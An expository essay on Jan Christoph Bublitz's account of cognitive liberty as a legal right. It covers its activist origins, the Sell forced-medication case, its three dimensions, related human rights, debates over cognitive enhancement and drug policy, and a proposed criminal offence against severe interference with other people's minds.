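# Jan Christoph Bublitz on cognitive liberty as a legal right

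## From activist slogan to legal right

Cognitive liberty is a person's legal sovereignty over their own mind. It consists of the freedom to alter one's own mental states and protection against others altering them without consent. No human rights treaty lists it by name. Lawyers and philosophers took it up as several technologies moved from the clinic into ordinary life: drugs that sharpen attention, devices that stimulate the brain, and scanners that give some information about what a person is thinking.

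Jan Christoph Bublitz is a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg who works on criminal law, legal theory and human rights. In a 2013 chapter, *My Mind Is Mine!? Cognitive Liberty as a Legal Concept*, he tried to give cognitive liberty a legal form. He later edited *The Law and Ethics of Freedom of Thought, Volume 1* (2021) with the American constitutional lawyer Marc Jonathan Blitz.

The phrase "cognitive liberty" came from campaigners. Around 2000 the lawyer Richard Glen Boire and the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia set up the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, an American nonprofit. According to In These Times' *Give Me Cognitive Liberty*, the group claimed that each individual has a right to independent thought, to "the full spectrum of his or her mind" and to more than one way of thinking. Sententia defined cognitive liberty in more chemical terms, as a right to control one's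 consciousness and one's "electrochemical thought process". *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) treats her definition as a pioneering step in the later debate.

They had two targets, drug prohibition and forced medication. Boire regarded prohibition as a war on states of consciousness, and in the essay *On Cognitive Liberty* described the War on Drugs as a "Frankensteinian machine". The Center opposed forced medication in the case of Charles Sell, a St. Louis dentist whom federal prosecutors had charged with Medicaid fraud in 1997. Sell was mentally unfit to stand trial, and the government wanted to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will so that he could be tried. On December 19, 2002, the Center submitted a brief to the US Supreme Court in support of Sell, and an excerpt appeared as Boire's *Forced Sanity* (2003). According to a summary in The Badger Herald (2003), a student newspaper,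 the brief argued that the medication violated Sell's First Amendment right to freedom of thought.

Sell won, but largely on other grounds. According to the ACLU's *U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Order to Forcibly Medicate Mentally Ill Defendant*, the Court vacated the order because the appeals court had not properly weighed Sell's liberty interest in being free from forced medication against the government's interest in trying him. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion for the Court did not use the First Amendment. It still allowed forced medication under four conditions, which Sommaggio, Mazzocca and colleagues (2017) list in *Cognitive liberty. A first step towards a human neuro-rights declaration*: there is a public interest in holding the trial, the drug restores competence without unwanted effects, no alternative treatment would work as well, and there are medical grounds for giving the drug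 to this patient.

### What the slogan lacked

In the same essay, Boire urged society to recognise a right to cognitive liberty and "immediately begin to define its contours". Turning the slogan into a legal right requires that definition, because a judge who has to apply the right needs to know who holds it, who owes the matching duty, what it covers, and when the state may override it.

Sell's case shows that the slogan left basic questions open. One is whether a man whom a court has found unfit for trial still has a right to control his own mind. If the right depends on mental competence, the people most likely to face forced medication are the first to lose it. Another is who must respect the right. Sententia claimed that the state cannot forcibly manipulate citizens' mental states without violating the First Amendment. But the First Amendment binds only government, so it doesn't cover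 an employer who presses staff to take stimulants or a stranger who spikes a drink.

The scope was even vaguer, since "the full spectrum" of a mind has no obvious limit. This vagueness remains a problem. Burks and Paulsen (2026), in *Cognitive Liberty and the Return of Individual Research Results*, asked whether researchers who scan volunteers' brains for amyloid-beta, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, should tell the volunteers what they find. Cognitive liberty supported different answers depending on how it was conceived.

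Boire's *Neurocops* (2004) considered medications that block the high from illegal drugs, and concluded that the government could not force anyone to take them "in the absence of extraordinary circumstances". A legal test would have to settle what counts as extraordinary. The article rests its case on rights that American lawyers already recognised: informed consent, bodily integrity and privacy, the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and freedom of thought. In *Neuroethical Considerations*, Sententia (2004) used cognitive liberty as a tool for assessing and encouraging new enhancement technologies, which makes it a policy standard that nobody can enforce in court.

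Some would add a remedy to the list of missing parts. Tech Policy Press' *Habeas Cogitationem* argues that an urgent writ is needed because a person whose mind is under threat may not be able to wait for a criminal trial.

### The argument of the 2013 chapter

Bublitz defines cognitive liberty as the right "to alter one's mental states with the help of neurotools" and equally to refuse to do so (p. 234, quoted in Ienca and Andorno, 2017, *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*). Neurotools, which range from pharmaceuticals to electrical stimulation, change mental states through the brain. He also calls this right mental self-determination.

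A broader formula appears two pages later: a right to "self-determine what is on (and in) one's mind". *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, singles out this wording. A person who changes her outlook by meditating, or loses it to a skilled propagandist, has no claim under the narrower version of the right because nobody used a neurotool, but she might have one under the broader version. Much of the later difficulty in saying what counts as a violation comes from this difference.

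Bublitz begins his argument for the right by observing that some interests are protected by strong legal rights while others may have no legal protection at all (p. 237). He spelled out this contrast a year later in *Crimes Against Minds*, where he and the criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel write that legal systems have detailed rules about what people may do to one another's bodies but very few about what they may do to one another's minds. Sommaggio and colleagues find this difference between mind and body throughout his work.

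The rules about bodies are detailed. According to a passage quoted by Douglas and Forsberg (2021) in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, a doctor who treats a patient, or anyone who touches another person, without valid consent may have to pay damages and can in theory be charged with assault, except in trivial cases. Sommaggio and colleagues note that many Western democracies protect people against mental injuries by treating those injuries as bodily ones. This helps a victim who develops a depressive disorder, but does little for a medically healthy person whose preferences or moods someone else has secretly shifted.

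Bublitz then points out that legal orders already take much for granted about minds. He finds it hard to imagine any conception of a legal subject that does not require a mind and mental capacities, such as deliberating and acting from reasons (p. 242). For example, a signature binds because the signatory understood and chose, and a court punishes an offender because the offender could have acted on reasons not to offend. He therefore calls cognitive liberty "the implicit assumption of any legal order based on individual self-determination and responsibility" (p. 243).

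According to Bublitz, every liberal legal order assumes a right to cognitive liberty, yet he concedes on page 242 that constitutions, human rights treaties and legal textbooks do not contain it. He aims to make the right explicit.

Bublitz writes that legal protection of the mind "cannot be identical to the protection of the body" and needs criteria of its own, which nobody has yet worked out. One reason is that grabbing a stranger's arm without permission usually wrongs her, but changing her opinion with a remark does not. Discussing his later work, Sommaggio and colleagues write that interfering with opinions cannot be unlawful in itself, since speech alone can change a mind.

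On page 251 Bublitz divides the right into three "interrelated but not identical dimensions":

- the liberty to change one's mind, and to choose whether and by what means to do so;
- protection against interventions by others, in order to preserve mental integrity;
- an ethical and legal obligation to promote cognitive liberty.

Bublitz's readers disagree about what the liberty to change one's mind amounts to. Ienca and Andorno use the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is the absence of obstacles, and positive liberty, which is the ability to take control of one's life. They class the freedom to alter one's mind as negative, meaning that nobody may prohibit it. Sommaggio and colleagues call the same side of the right "positive" and describe it as the view that neurotechnologies "should be widely available to anyone who wants them". A government that lifts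 a ban on a stimulant has met its whole obligation under the negative reading, but under the positive one it may also have to make sure people can get the drug, which could be expensive. If Bublitz's right includes any such claim, it would have to come from the duty to promote, and the short statement of that duty does not specify how much promotion a state owes.

Bublitz's legal right improves on the slogan by specifying a holder, the legal subject, and a scope that can at least be debated. His 2014 article with Merkel extended the protection beyond the state to severe interference by third parties and proposed a corresponding criminal offence. The right still needs a test for its limits, and existing rights are instructive here.

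### Four rights already in the neighbourhood

Sommaggio and colleagues report that Bublitz finds four recognised rights close to cognitive liberty: freedom of thought, the free development of personality, privacy and mental integrity. A new right would be superfluous if one of these already protected cognitive liberty.

Freedom of thought seems to be the existing right closest to cognitive liberty. Article 18 of both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it together with conscience and religion, and the UN Human Rights Committee has held that it extends to thoughts on all matters. According to The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is under threat*, Ahmed Shaheed, a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 2021 that the right should protect people from having to reveal their thoughts and from being punished for them. But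 moods, attention and memory are not obviously "thought", so it is unclear whether a patient who refuses a drug that flattens her emotions has a claim under Article 18. Judges have had few occasions to decide. *How does the law protect our thoughts* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) introduces a survey of eighteen jurisdictions by scholars who began with the worry that no country's courts or legislature had developed the right.

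The free development of personality, which appears in Articles 22 and 29 of the Universal Declaration and in Article 2 of the German constitution, has the opposite problem of being too broad. It covers a person who wants to become calmer or quicker by chemical means, but also nearly anything else a person might want to do. Other people's rights and ordinary legislation can therefore override it easily, and it provides no particular reason to treat the mind with more care than a hobby.

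The right to privacy, in Article 12 of the Universal Declaration and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applies most clearly when someone tries to obtain information about a person. Even then, Ienca and Andorno doubt that the traditional right clearly covers brain data, partly because lawyers have never agreed on a definition of privacy. The right fits less well when someone alters a mind, since a person can slip a sedative into a colleague's coffee without learning anything about him. The European Court of Human Rights has extended "private life" to include psychological integrity, which narrows this gap for people who want to be left alone but gives no clear answer to those who want to change themselves.

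The remaining option is mental integrity, which Article 3 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects alongside bodily integrity. But as Sommaggio and colleagues point out, the Charter binds only EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law. Mental integrity also covers only one side of Bublitz's right, because it protects people's minds from others but does not entitle them to alter their own. And if lawyers take integrity to mean freedom from harm, secretly giving a bad-tempered man a drug that makes him kinder might not violate it.

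These rights differ in strength as well as content. No interference with an absolute right can be justified, whatever the public interest. Freedom of thought is one of the few absolute rights. The Human Rights Committee, in a passage Ienca quotes, allows no "limitations whatsoever" on it, but permits limits on how people manifest their beliefs. The law may limit a qualified right for a legitimate aim if the limit is necessary and proportionate. Privacy is the standard example. Article 8(2) lets public authorities interfere with it when the law provides for the interference and it is necessary in a democratic society for aims such as preventing crime or protecting health.

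Which kind is cognitive liberty? In *Sell* the Court treated the interest in refusing medication as something to be weighed, which is how qualified rights work. Had the Justices accepted an absolute right to refuse, there would have been nothing to weigh. But the definition on page 234 joins refusing and altering in a single phrase, and an absolute right to alter one's mind would forbid the state to ban any mind-altering drug, however dangerous to bystanders. Making the whole right qualified avoids that result at a price, because crime prevention and public health then become possible grounds for changing people's minds by force. (Bublitz later turned to freedom of thought, the absolute one.)

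### From what the law assumes to what a person can claim

In the chapter's boldest step, Bublitz argues from the premise that legal orders assume persons who govern their own minds to the conclusion that those persons have an enforceable right to do so. Even if the premise is correct, the conclusion may not follow.

The law's assumptions about people don't establish rights without a further premise. Criminal courts, for example, assume that defendants have working memories, but nobody concludes that a forgetful citizen has a claim against the state. An assumption about what people are normally like gives lawmakers a reason to care whether it is true, but that alone doesn't establish that each person should have a right, or against whom.

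A better version of the argument concerns blame. A state that remodelled a citizen's desires and then punished him for acting on them would have destroyed its own ground for punishing him. That seems right, and it is a serious constraint on governments. But it applies mainly to whoever does the blaming, and so less to a private manipulator. It also protects the mind only as far as responsibility requires. A woman whose mood someone has secretly brightened can still deliberate and act for reasons, so she remains a full legal subject. Sell is also an awkward case for the argument, because the government wanted to medicate him to restore the capacities that a trial presupposes. If what matters is that legal subjects have those capacities, the argument favours the prosecutors. Sovereignty over one's mind includes the power to refuse an improvement, but the law's presupposition that people have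 these capacities does not establish that power.

Ienca and Andorno rely even more on the claim that cognitive liberty is the substrate of all other liberties. They argue that it therefore cannot be reduced to existing rights, and so escapes the charge of "rights inflation", the habit of calling everything desirable a human right. But this reason is not enough, since life is also a substrate of every other liberty and an existing right covers it.

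The same article sets out more useful tests. The philosopher James Nickel asks whether a proposed right concerns a very important good, answers a common and serious threat to it, imposes justifiable burdens, and is feasible in most countries. Sommaggio and colleagues think no one could deny that cognitive liberty passes. They have a strong case on the importance of the good, where Bublitz's presupposition argument is most useful. The threat is less clear. Forced medication was real, but in their own survey of the technology in 2017, they found that marketers could not yet steer customers without the customers noticing, and that no technique could selectively edit memories. The international lawyer Philip Alston adds that a new human right must be precise enough to yield identifiable rights and obligations. A right whose criteria are, in its author's words, "yet-to-be worked-out" does not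 yet meet that standard.

Other arguments for a right over the mind do not need that presupposition. Douglas and Forsberg distinguish three: intuitions about particular cases, consistency with the right to bodily integrity, and the need that new technology creates. The argument from consistency is probably the hardest to reject for anyone who already accepts that patients may refuse an injection, and it is compatible with Bublitz's view that the detailed rules for minds must differ from those for bodies. Thomas Douglas has since written a book defending a right against mental interference on the basis of intuitions about cases and self-ownership, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) describes. Douglas writes about interference by others, but self-ownership, if one accepts it, would also support the freedom to change one's own mind, because owners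 may usually alter what they own. The appeal to responsible legal subjects offers very little support for that freedom.

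## The freedom to alter one's own mind

Bublitz's better argument for the freedom to alter one's own mind concerns the burden of proof. In 2009 he and six colleagues published a memorandum in a German popular science magazine on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or devices by healthy people to improve attention, memory, mood or other mental capacities. They claimed that those who want to restrict enhancement have to justify doing so, not those who want to enhance themselves. Bublitz recounts that a leading newspaper called the memorandum a "declaration of war against mental health", and that critics complained it assumed the liberty it was supposed to establish.

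Bublitz replies that the complaint confuses ethics with law. An ethicist may draw on any religious or philosophical view to say what a good life is. A legislator who bans something uses force, and in a liberal state that requires a reason based on the interests of other people or of society. The presumption of liberty means that people should decide for themselves whether to take a pill that alters their mind, even if taking it is unwise. The law already lets people make such decisions about their bodies, such as having cosmetic surgery or taking up sports that could kill them. If cosmetic surgery makes others feel they need it too, Bublitz thinks society should criticise it but not ban it.

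Under the principle of state neutrality, a ban must also rest on reasons that everyone it binds could in principle accept, so disapproval of a mental state is not enough. Some critics say that enhancement makes people inauthentic, but that presupposes a true self to which they should be faithful. An existentialist thinks people create themselves, and a Buddhist may deny that selves exist. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement fails to respect life as a gift. Bublitz answers that he feels indebted to his parents and teachers but not to a creator, and that the state may not impose reverence on people who don't share it. He admits that courts apply neutrality unevenly. For example, the European Court of Human Rights allowed crucifixes in Italian classrooms, while the German Constitutional Court ruled against them.

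### How strong the freedom is

Even if the state must always give a reason, a weak one might be enough. The German Constitutional Court required very little justification for the ban on cannabis. It classed taking the drug as part of the free development of personality, but only in that right's weakest form, which also covers feeding pigeons and riding horses in the woods, and which gives way to any reasonable public interest.

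Bublitz thinks the Court missed what is special about changing oneself. Swallowing a pill does not in itself interfere with anyone else, and the law strongly protects the personality that results. If a pill permanently turned people into cognitive super-humans, the state could not order them to change back, so he finds it hard to see what entitles the state to forbid the pill.

This argument is too quick. A state can't make someone unlearn how to build a bomb, yet it may have good reason to restrict the instructions. The thought experiment also concerns a permanent change, whereas a cannabis user is high for a few hours, and the law already limits what people may do while high, such as driving. But limits on driving are much milder than a ban on the drug, which helps Bublitz's case. He also concedes that transforming oneself is not an entirely private matter, and asks only that the state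 meet a higher threshold before it intervenes.

The strength of the protection depends partly on the means a person uses. Bublitz gives thinking and bodily activities such as yoga the most protection, and dealings with other people the least. Tools and substances, "from drugs to books", come in between, but closer to thinking because they mainly change the user's inner world. A ban is also more serious when nothing else produces a similar state. Oddly, this means a government could more easily justify banning a mild stimulant, which coffee can replace, than LSD.

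### Which reasons for a ban could pass

Bublitz treats cognitive liberty as a qualified right, though one of the strongest, so proportionate restrictions can be justified, and harm to the user counts in their favor. He accepts restrictions on drugs with strong side effects, such as heroin, but wants the state to try milder measures first, such as allowing access under trained supervision. He sees criminal punishment as a last resort because it may harm the user more than the drug does.

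Harm to other people can also justify restricting a drug, and one that made its users violent would be an easy case. Harm to society at large is harder to judge. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the drug soma is safe for those who take it but leaves them too content to criticise anything. Bublitz points out that much of the damage in the novel comes from an authoritarian regime, and that Huxley later wrote *Island*, in which psychedelics help people build a peaceful society. Novels can't establish how a drug would affect a real society. Bublitz would allow restrictions if the damage to society were severe, perhaps because the drug undermined guilt, empathy or solidarity.

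Fairness is a weaker reason to ban enhancers. People already have very unequal mental abilities, and a state could address this concern by distributing an enhancer instead of banning it. Bublitz makes an exception for exams at state universities, where grading enhanced and unenhanced students by the same standard would arguably breach the German rule against treating unlike cases alike.

Bublitz takes social pressure most seriously. If enough of her colleagues take a stimulant, a woman who would rather not may lose out at work, and she wants to protect her own cognitive liberty. But on his view, pressure alone does not justify a ban. Meditation would create the same pressure if it sharpened the mind, and nobody would think of banning it. Pressure matters when the drug has unacceptable side effects, and legislators must decide how much risk is acceptable. He considers dulled emotions an unacceptable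 side effect. He does not count becoming cleverer as a harm, even to someone who prefers an "anti-intellectual rural life", because the benefits are "so evident". That is hard to reconcile with his refusal to let the state act on Sandel's idea of a good life, although he is right that the state favours somebody's idea of a good life whether it permits or forbids enhancers.

Worries about fairness and pressure also depend on enhancers working. The memorandum's review of the evidence found no reliable data showing significant effects, mostly because there were too few controlled studies.

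For drug prohibition, these tests require a judgment about each substance, and they make it hard to defend punishing adults for using a relatively safe one. Bublitz wants harm reduction to replace prohibition as the default. He thinks that, outside competitive settings, few social interests are strong enough to justify restricting someone who explores her own mind with psychedelics. Drug-policy groups have taken a similar argument to the United Nations. IDPC & Instituto RIA's *On the right to freedom of thought* (2021), a submission to the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, uses freedom of thought and cognitive liberty to challenge the global drug control regime. This strategy is risky because freedom of thought is absolute, so a court that did not want to strike down every drug ban would have good reason to rule that it does not cover drug use at all.

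### Why opponents of enhancement should accept the right

Bioconservatives oppose the use of technology to enhance healthy human beings. Bublitz claims that they should embrace cognitive liberty, because the protection they want from enhancement leads to a right that also permits it. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to psychoactive substances without their consent, for instance by slipping an enhancer into their coffee.
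2. The law should enforce this duty.
3. A legal duty implies that someone holds a matching right.
4. Nobody has a claim that another person enhance herself, so everyone is free not to.
5. The right must belong to the individual. If it belonged to the state, the state could consent on citizens' behalf, and might do so for economic gain or to make people behave better.
6. Individuals can waive their rights. If a woman may let someone else alter her mind, she may alter it herself.

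The fifth step should worry bioconservatives, since a majority that shares their views today may not last. The sixth step is the weak one because, as Bublitz notes, a law that forbids others to kill you does not imply that you may kill yourself. A critic could likewise insist that people cannot waive the right over their own minds. Bublitz answers that critics already accept such waivers when patients consent to therapy, and that rights nobody can waive seem to protect a collective taboo more than an individual.

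But even a right that people can waive gives them less than Bublitz needs. A woman who consents releases another person from a duty owed to her, but all other laws still apply. A patient's consent means that the surgeon is not assaulting her, but the surgeon still needs a licence. A bioconservative can therefore accept all six steps and still support a ban to protect third parties. To resist the ban, the woman needs a right against being stopped, and to establish that right, Bublitz must return to the presumption of liberty, which his critics reject.

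### A patient who asked to be happier

In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues published *How Happy Is Too Happy?*, which discusses a patient who wanted more from his treatment than his doctor would give. The patient was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had eased his symptoms. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes the case in detail.

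When the man needed a new battery, Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of ten. At one volt his well-being was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At four volts his well-being reached 10 and the anxiety vanished. At five volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on three volts, where both were roughly normal. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

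Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their moods to rise and fall. The man gave in, and some time later he stopped coming to his check-ups. Synofzik and his colleagues wrote that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient wants it, and that patients don't set their own pacemakers either. They didn't think using stimulation to become happier was necessarily unethical, but objected that it was expensive and that nobody had shown it to be beneficial. Nautilus puts the price at $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care, but most of that is irrelevant to a man who already has the electrodes.

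In 2015, Bublitz discussed a patient whose mood was produced by electricity. He observed that if a person had the same mood naturally, nobody else would have any claim over it. At first sight, he thought, the same must be true of the patient's mood. If so, the state could not order the patient to be gloomier, and it would need a strong reason to forbid a higher setting.

This does not mean that Synofzik had to provide one. A doctor who declines to help does not prevent the patient from going elsewhere, and he may refuse to take a risk he considers medically unjustified. Under the freedom to alter, he could not change the voltage against the man's wishes, and arguably could not obstruct a colleague willing to raise it. The case is harder if the law lets only doctors adjust the device and every doctor refuses, because the law itself then obstructs the patient and the state has to justify it.

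It might succeed. Nautilus also describes a 1986 case of an American woman who controlled a stimulator that surgeons had implanted to relieve her chronic pain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days using it, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an irregular heartbeat and an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her case is a good reason for some medical control over the settings, though a request to be a little happier is far less extreme than what she did.

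### Being left alone and being supplied

Dore-Horgan and Douglas (2026), in *Thinking What We Want*, defend a moral right against interference with people's attempts to gain control over their thoughts. They leave open whether anyone must supply the means. One of their examples is a man who has given up smoking but keeps having unwanted thoughts about cigarettes. If a technique could suppress them, others should not stop him from using it. They argue that people have a powerful interest in controlling their thoughts, because well-being depends heavily on what goes on in the mind, and that a person's thoughts, like her body, are her own business. These reasons support the freedom to alter one's own mind more directly than Bublitz's appeal to responsible legal subjects does.

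In other respects, Dore-Horgan and Douglas claim less than Bublitz does. Someone who takes a drug to hallucinate may be trying to lose control, so they expressly decline to argue for drug reform. They also exclude at least some cases in which a person would use the control to breach a moral duty. In their examples, Jon wants to train his brain to resist evidence of global warming, Iris wants a pill that strengthens her racist attitudes, and Henry wants an implant that blocks his memory of an assault he committed. Others who have overwhelming evidence of these plans may intervene without owing an apology.

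These are plausible moral judgments about Jon and Iris, but they would make dangerous law. An official would have to decide which beliefs are false before deciding who may have a device, and state neutrality is meant to prevent that. Dore-Horgan and Douglas concede that the law may have other reasons to protect access to false or hateful speech.

Henry's case is closer to that of soldiers who take a drug to blunt their memories of killing, which Bublitz also considers. He doubts that the state may order a justified killing and then deny the soldiers relief. However, the state may make a guilty offender confront what he did as part of his sentence. This gives a court a reason to deny Henry the implant, but it doesn't give other people general permission to do so.

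Bublitz is cautious about whether states must provide the means to alter one's mind. He thinks they might owe resources to people who lack a bare minimum of mental capacity, such as patients with Alzheimer's disease. In his view, no state may bar patients from an effective therapy, but he doesn't think this obliges the state to pay for one. He would spend public money on treatment before enhancement.

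Legal scholars who apply the right to the rehabilitation of offenders go further and argue that a state may sometimes owe convicted people neurotechnology, for instance if persistent sexual urges or sudden impulses to attack others keep them from living the lives they want. They derive the right from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the European Court has recognised a right to self-determination, and they avoid freedom of thought because it is absolute. Whether a prisoner can freely accept such an offer is a separate question. Bublitz's argument about blame supports their view, because a state that punishes people for acts they could barely control has a reason to help them gain control.

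The case law supports them less. A Dutch man with a degenerative muscle disease asked the Court to make the state provide a robotic arm. The Court accepted that Article 8 can require states to provide things, but it rejected his complaint because he already had an adapted electric wheelchair and national authorities were better placed to allocate health funds. It would probably also reject a complaint from a prisoner who wanted a brain stimulator of uncertain benefit.

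### Psychedelics beyond the clinic

In 2013 Bublitz called for an end to the ban on psychedelics in therapy, provided that the substances were effective and relatively safe. In a 2025 interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he said that Switzerland and the Czech Republic already allow medical use, and that psilocybin and MDMA may soon be used to treat depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. He credited this change mainly to medical research, but thought that scholars and activists who championed cognitive liberty had helped make it possible.

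He was more guarded about use outside medicine. The 2013 chapter found few interests strong enough to justify restricting psychedelic exploration, but in the UOC interview he called it an "intriguing question" whether cognitive liberty extends beyond medical contexts, and raised the possibility of a moratorium on non-medical brain implants. Biotech startups, he noted, are looking for ways to induce particular mental states without the severe side effects of many illegal drugs. If they succeed, governments will no longer be able to justify restrictions by pointing to harm to the user, and will have to explain why they object to the mental states themselves.

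## Protection against alteration by others

The freedom to choose one's own mental states is worth little if other people may change them without consent. In *Crimes Against Minds*, Bublitz and Merkel develop this protective side of the right and propose a new criminal offence to close the gap between the legal protection of bodies and that of minds.

### Mental harm and brain injury

Some courts already treat mental harm as bodily harm, but this does not fully close the gap. Douglas and Forsberg explain that in English criminal law, psychological harm counts as "actual bodily harm" only if it is a recognisable psychiatric illness and medical experts confirm it, so fear, distress and panic are not enough.

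Bublitz and Merkel accept that a mind can't change unless a brain changes too, but they deny that lawyers may therefore equate the two. A brain changes when its owner learns a phone number or falls in love, and nothing in the physical change marks it as an injury. Psychiatrists identify many disorders by their mental symptoms. Lawmakers who wanted to protect brain states would have to identify the relevant ones by their effects on the mind, so they would really be protecting minds. Scientists may one day describe despair in purely physical terms, but Bublitz and Merkel think that until then, equating mind and brain hides distinctions that the law needs.

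One distinction is between making people ill and making them want something else. In an example from Bublitz and Merkel, a restaurant spikes its guests' drinks with an appetite stimulant. The guests order more food and feel well, so they have no psychiatric injury. A prosecutor could call the spiked drink an interference with their bodies, but the main wrong is that the restaurant tampered with their decision about how much to eat. Bublitz and Merkel note that food experts have accused some companies of adding appetite stimulants to their products.

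In another example, an online store uses subliminal images to influence what customers buy without their noticing. Nobody touches the customers or tells them anything false, so neither assault nor fraud is an obvious charge. In a third, someone covertly changes a patient's brain activity through an implanted electrode. The patient agreed to the surgery, and the intruder may never come near him. A law against computer hacking might apply, but it would treat the crime like tampering with any other electronic device.

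Victims might sue instead, but in many European countries damages only compensate for a loss, and Bublitz and Merkel doubt that compensation alone would deter anyone from interfering with minds.

### The proposed offence

The offence would cover severe interventions into other people's minds. It rests on a duty quoted in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025): nobody may severely interfere with another person's mental integrity "by undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". On this model, a prosecutor would have to prove a serious effect and one of those two methods. The right protects against unwanted intrusions, so someone who agreed to the intervention would have no complaint.

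The second method has precedents. French criminal law punishes the fraudulent abuse of a person's ignorance or weakness. A 1999 Swiss report on religious sects proposed punishing anyone who repeatedly and systematically tried to impair another person's capacity for autonomous judgment.

The intruder who takes over a patient's electrode could easily be guilty of the new offence. The restaurant and the online store are harder cases, because an extra dessert or an unwanted pair of shoes is hardly a severe interference. A threshold high enough to keep trivial cases out of court may exclude these two examples, which were supposed to help show why the law needs the offence. Bublitz and Merkel concede that their terms are vague, but reply that lawyers routinely make such terms precise case by case. That answer is reasonable for a human right but less so for a crime, because people need to know in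 advance what they can go to prison for.

### Direct and indirect interventions

Speech alone can change a mind, so the right must distinguish permitted from forbidden influence. In a passage that Ligthart quotes, Bublitz limits the right to interferences that go beyond what is "reasonable in a highly cooperative, interactive, and communicative society". He thinks interventions are unreasonable in this sense when they bypass a person's mental control.

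To identify them, he and Merkel distinguish between indirect and direct interventions in the mind. Indirect interventions are stimuli that people perceive through their senses, consciously or not, and then process psychologically. Speech is the standard example. Direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, reach the brain by other routes.

Bublitz himself pointed out that "direct" is a misleading word for this, in a comment published with Focquaert and Schermer's reply, *Moral Enhancement* (2015). He imagines one person watching psychedelic patterns on a screen and another swallowing a pill that produces the same visions. The pill has to pass through digestion and the bloodstream before it affects the visual system, while light from the screen sets off brain processes as soon as it hits the retina, so the screen is more direct in that sense. Talking and drugs also both act on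 the mind and the brain, as every intervention does. He distinguishes them only by whether the stimulus arrives through the senses.

He argues that the route matters because it affects how much control people have. A woman who hears an argument can question it or walk away, but she has no comparable way of resisting an electric current in her brain. In his chapter *Why Means Matter*, he therefore proposes that the law prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech.

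The opposing view, the parity principle, holds that when someone's mind is changed, only the effects on that person matter morally, not the means. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) defends it against Bublitz and Merkel in *Cognitive Enhancement*. He argues that indirect influences, which people process psychologically, can destroy their control just as thoroughly as direct ones, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He adds that indirect influence now threatens autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct influence does, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

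Bublitz concedes that people don't fully control their emotional reactions to a heartbreaking film about refugees, and that they have less control over stimuli they don't notice. But he suggests that even then the brain has more control over sensory stimuli, because evolution shaped it to process them. This is not very convincing, because a brain that evolved to respond to food, faces and threats may be easy to steer with pictures of them.

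A better defence of the rule is that banning harmful persuasion would also endanger a great deal of valuable speech, while very little of value depends on being free to drug people secretly. This holds even if Levy is right that words and images do more damage overall. The law makes a similar distinction about bodies. Douglas and Forsberg observe that someone who makes you retch by spiking your drink infringes your right to bodily integrity, but someone who does it by telling a disgusting story does not.

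But the right can't be limited to direct interventions, because that would take away protection people already have. Ligthart shows that under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, oral threats, harassment of close relatives and defamation can already infringe a person's mental integrity, though all of them work indirectly, through the senses. Ligthart would therefore include every significant interference without consent, and consider directness only when asking whether the interference was justified.

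Bublitz has also defined interferences with mental integrity as substantive alterations of mental functioning, capacities or important mental states, including improvements that the person did not agree to. Secretly drugging a bad-tempered man to make him kinder would therefore infringe his right to mental integrity.

### Would strong protection restrict everyone else?

Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, argues that no such line can be maintained. His title refers to an old problem for libertarians. If property rights forbid every intrusion, you may not cook with the window open, because particles of your dinner will drift into your neighbour's house. Each owner's rights then prevent the others from using what they own. Crutchfield thinks a strong right over one's mind has the same result, because people constantly alter one another's mental states by ordinary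 behaviour. The wording of a choice affects which option people pick, and a loud motor may make the neighbours less helpful.

Bublitz tests several criteria for separating the influences that worry defenders of cognitive liberty from those that do not, but each fails in some cases.

| Proposed mark of forbidden influence | Crutchfield's counterexample |
|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | The wording of a choice does too |
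| It uses trickery | Openly forcing treatment on prisoners involves none |
| It uses pressure | Secretly drugging someone involves none |
| It does not arrive through the senses | Pills pass through the mouth, and dubious advertising through the eyes and ears |
| It is intentional | Picture framers intend to change how a painting looks |
| It has a large effect | Wording can turn people against a public health measure |

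The objection about pills fails. A pill touches the tongue, but it would work equally well without any taste, so it does not change the mind by being perceived. The objection about advertising is sound, and Levy also makes it.

A more general weakness is that Crutchfield considers the criteria separately and expects each one to classify every case, which the law rarely requires. Theft, fraud and blackmail are all wrongful ways of getting someone's money, but no single feature separates them from honest trade. A law of mental interference could likewise forbid secret drugging on one ground and forced treatment on another, with a threshold of severity so that it doesn't cover picture framers.

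Crutchfield also has to explain why it is wrong for a government to drug the water to make citizens obedient. He answers that it violates their bodily integrity. But Douglas and Forsberg describe a budding neuroscientist who notices that her housemate's leg is sore, creeps into his room at night and, without touching him, reduces the pain by holding magnets just above his scalp. She has wronged him, but it is doubtful that a right against bodily interference would cover this.

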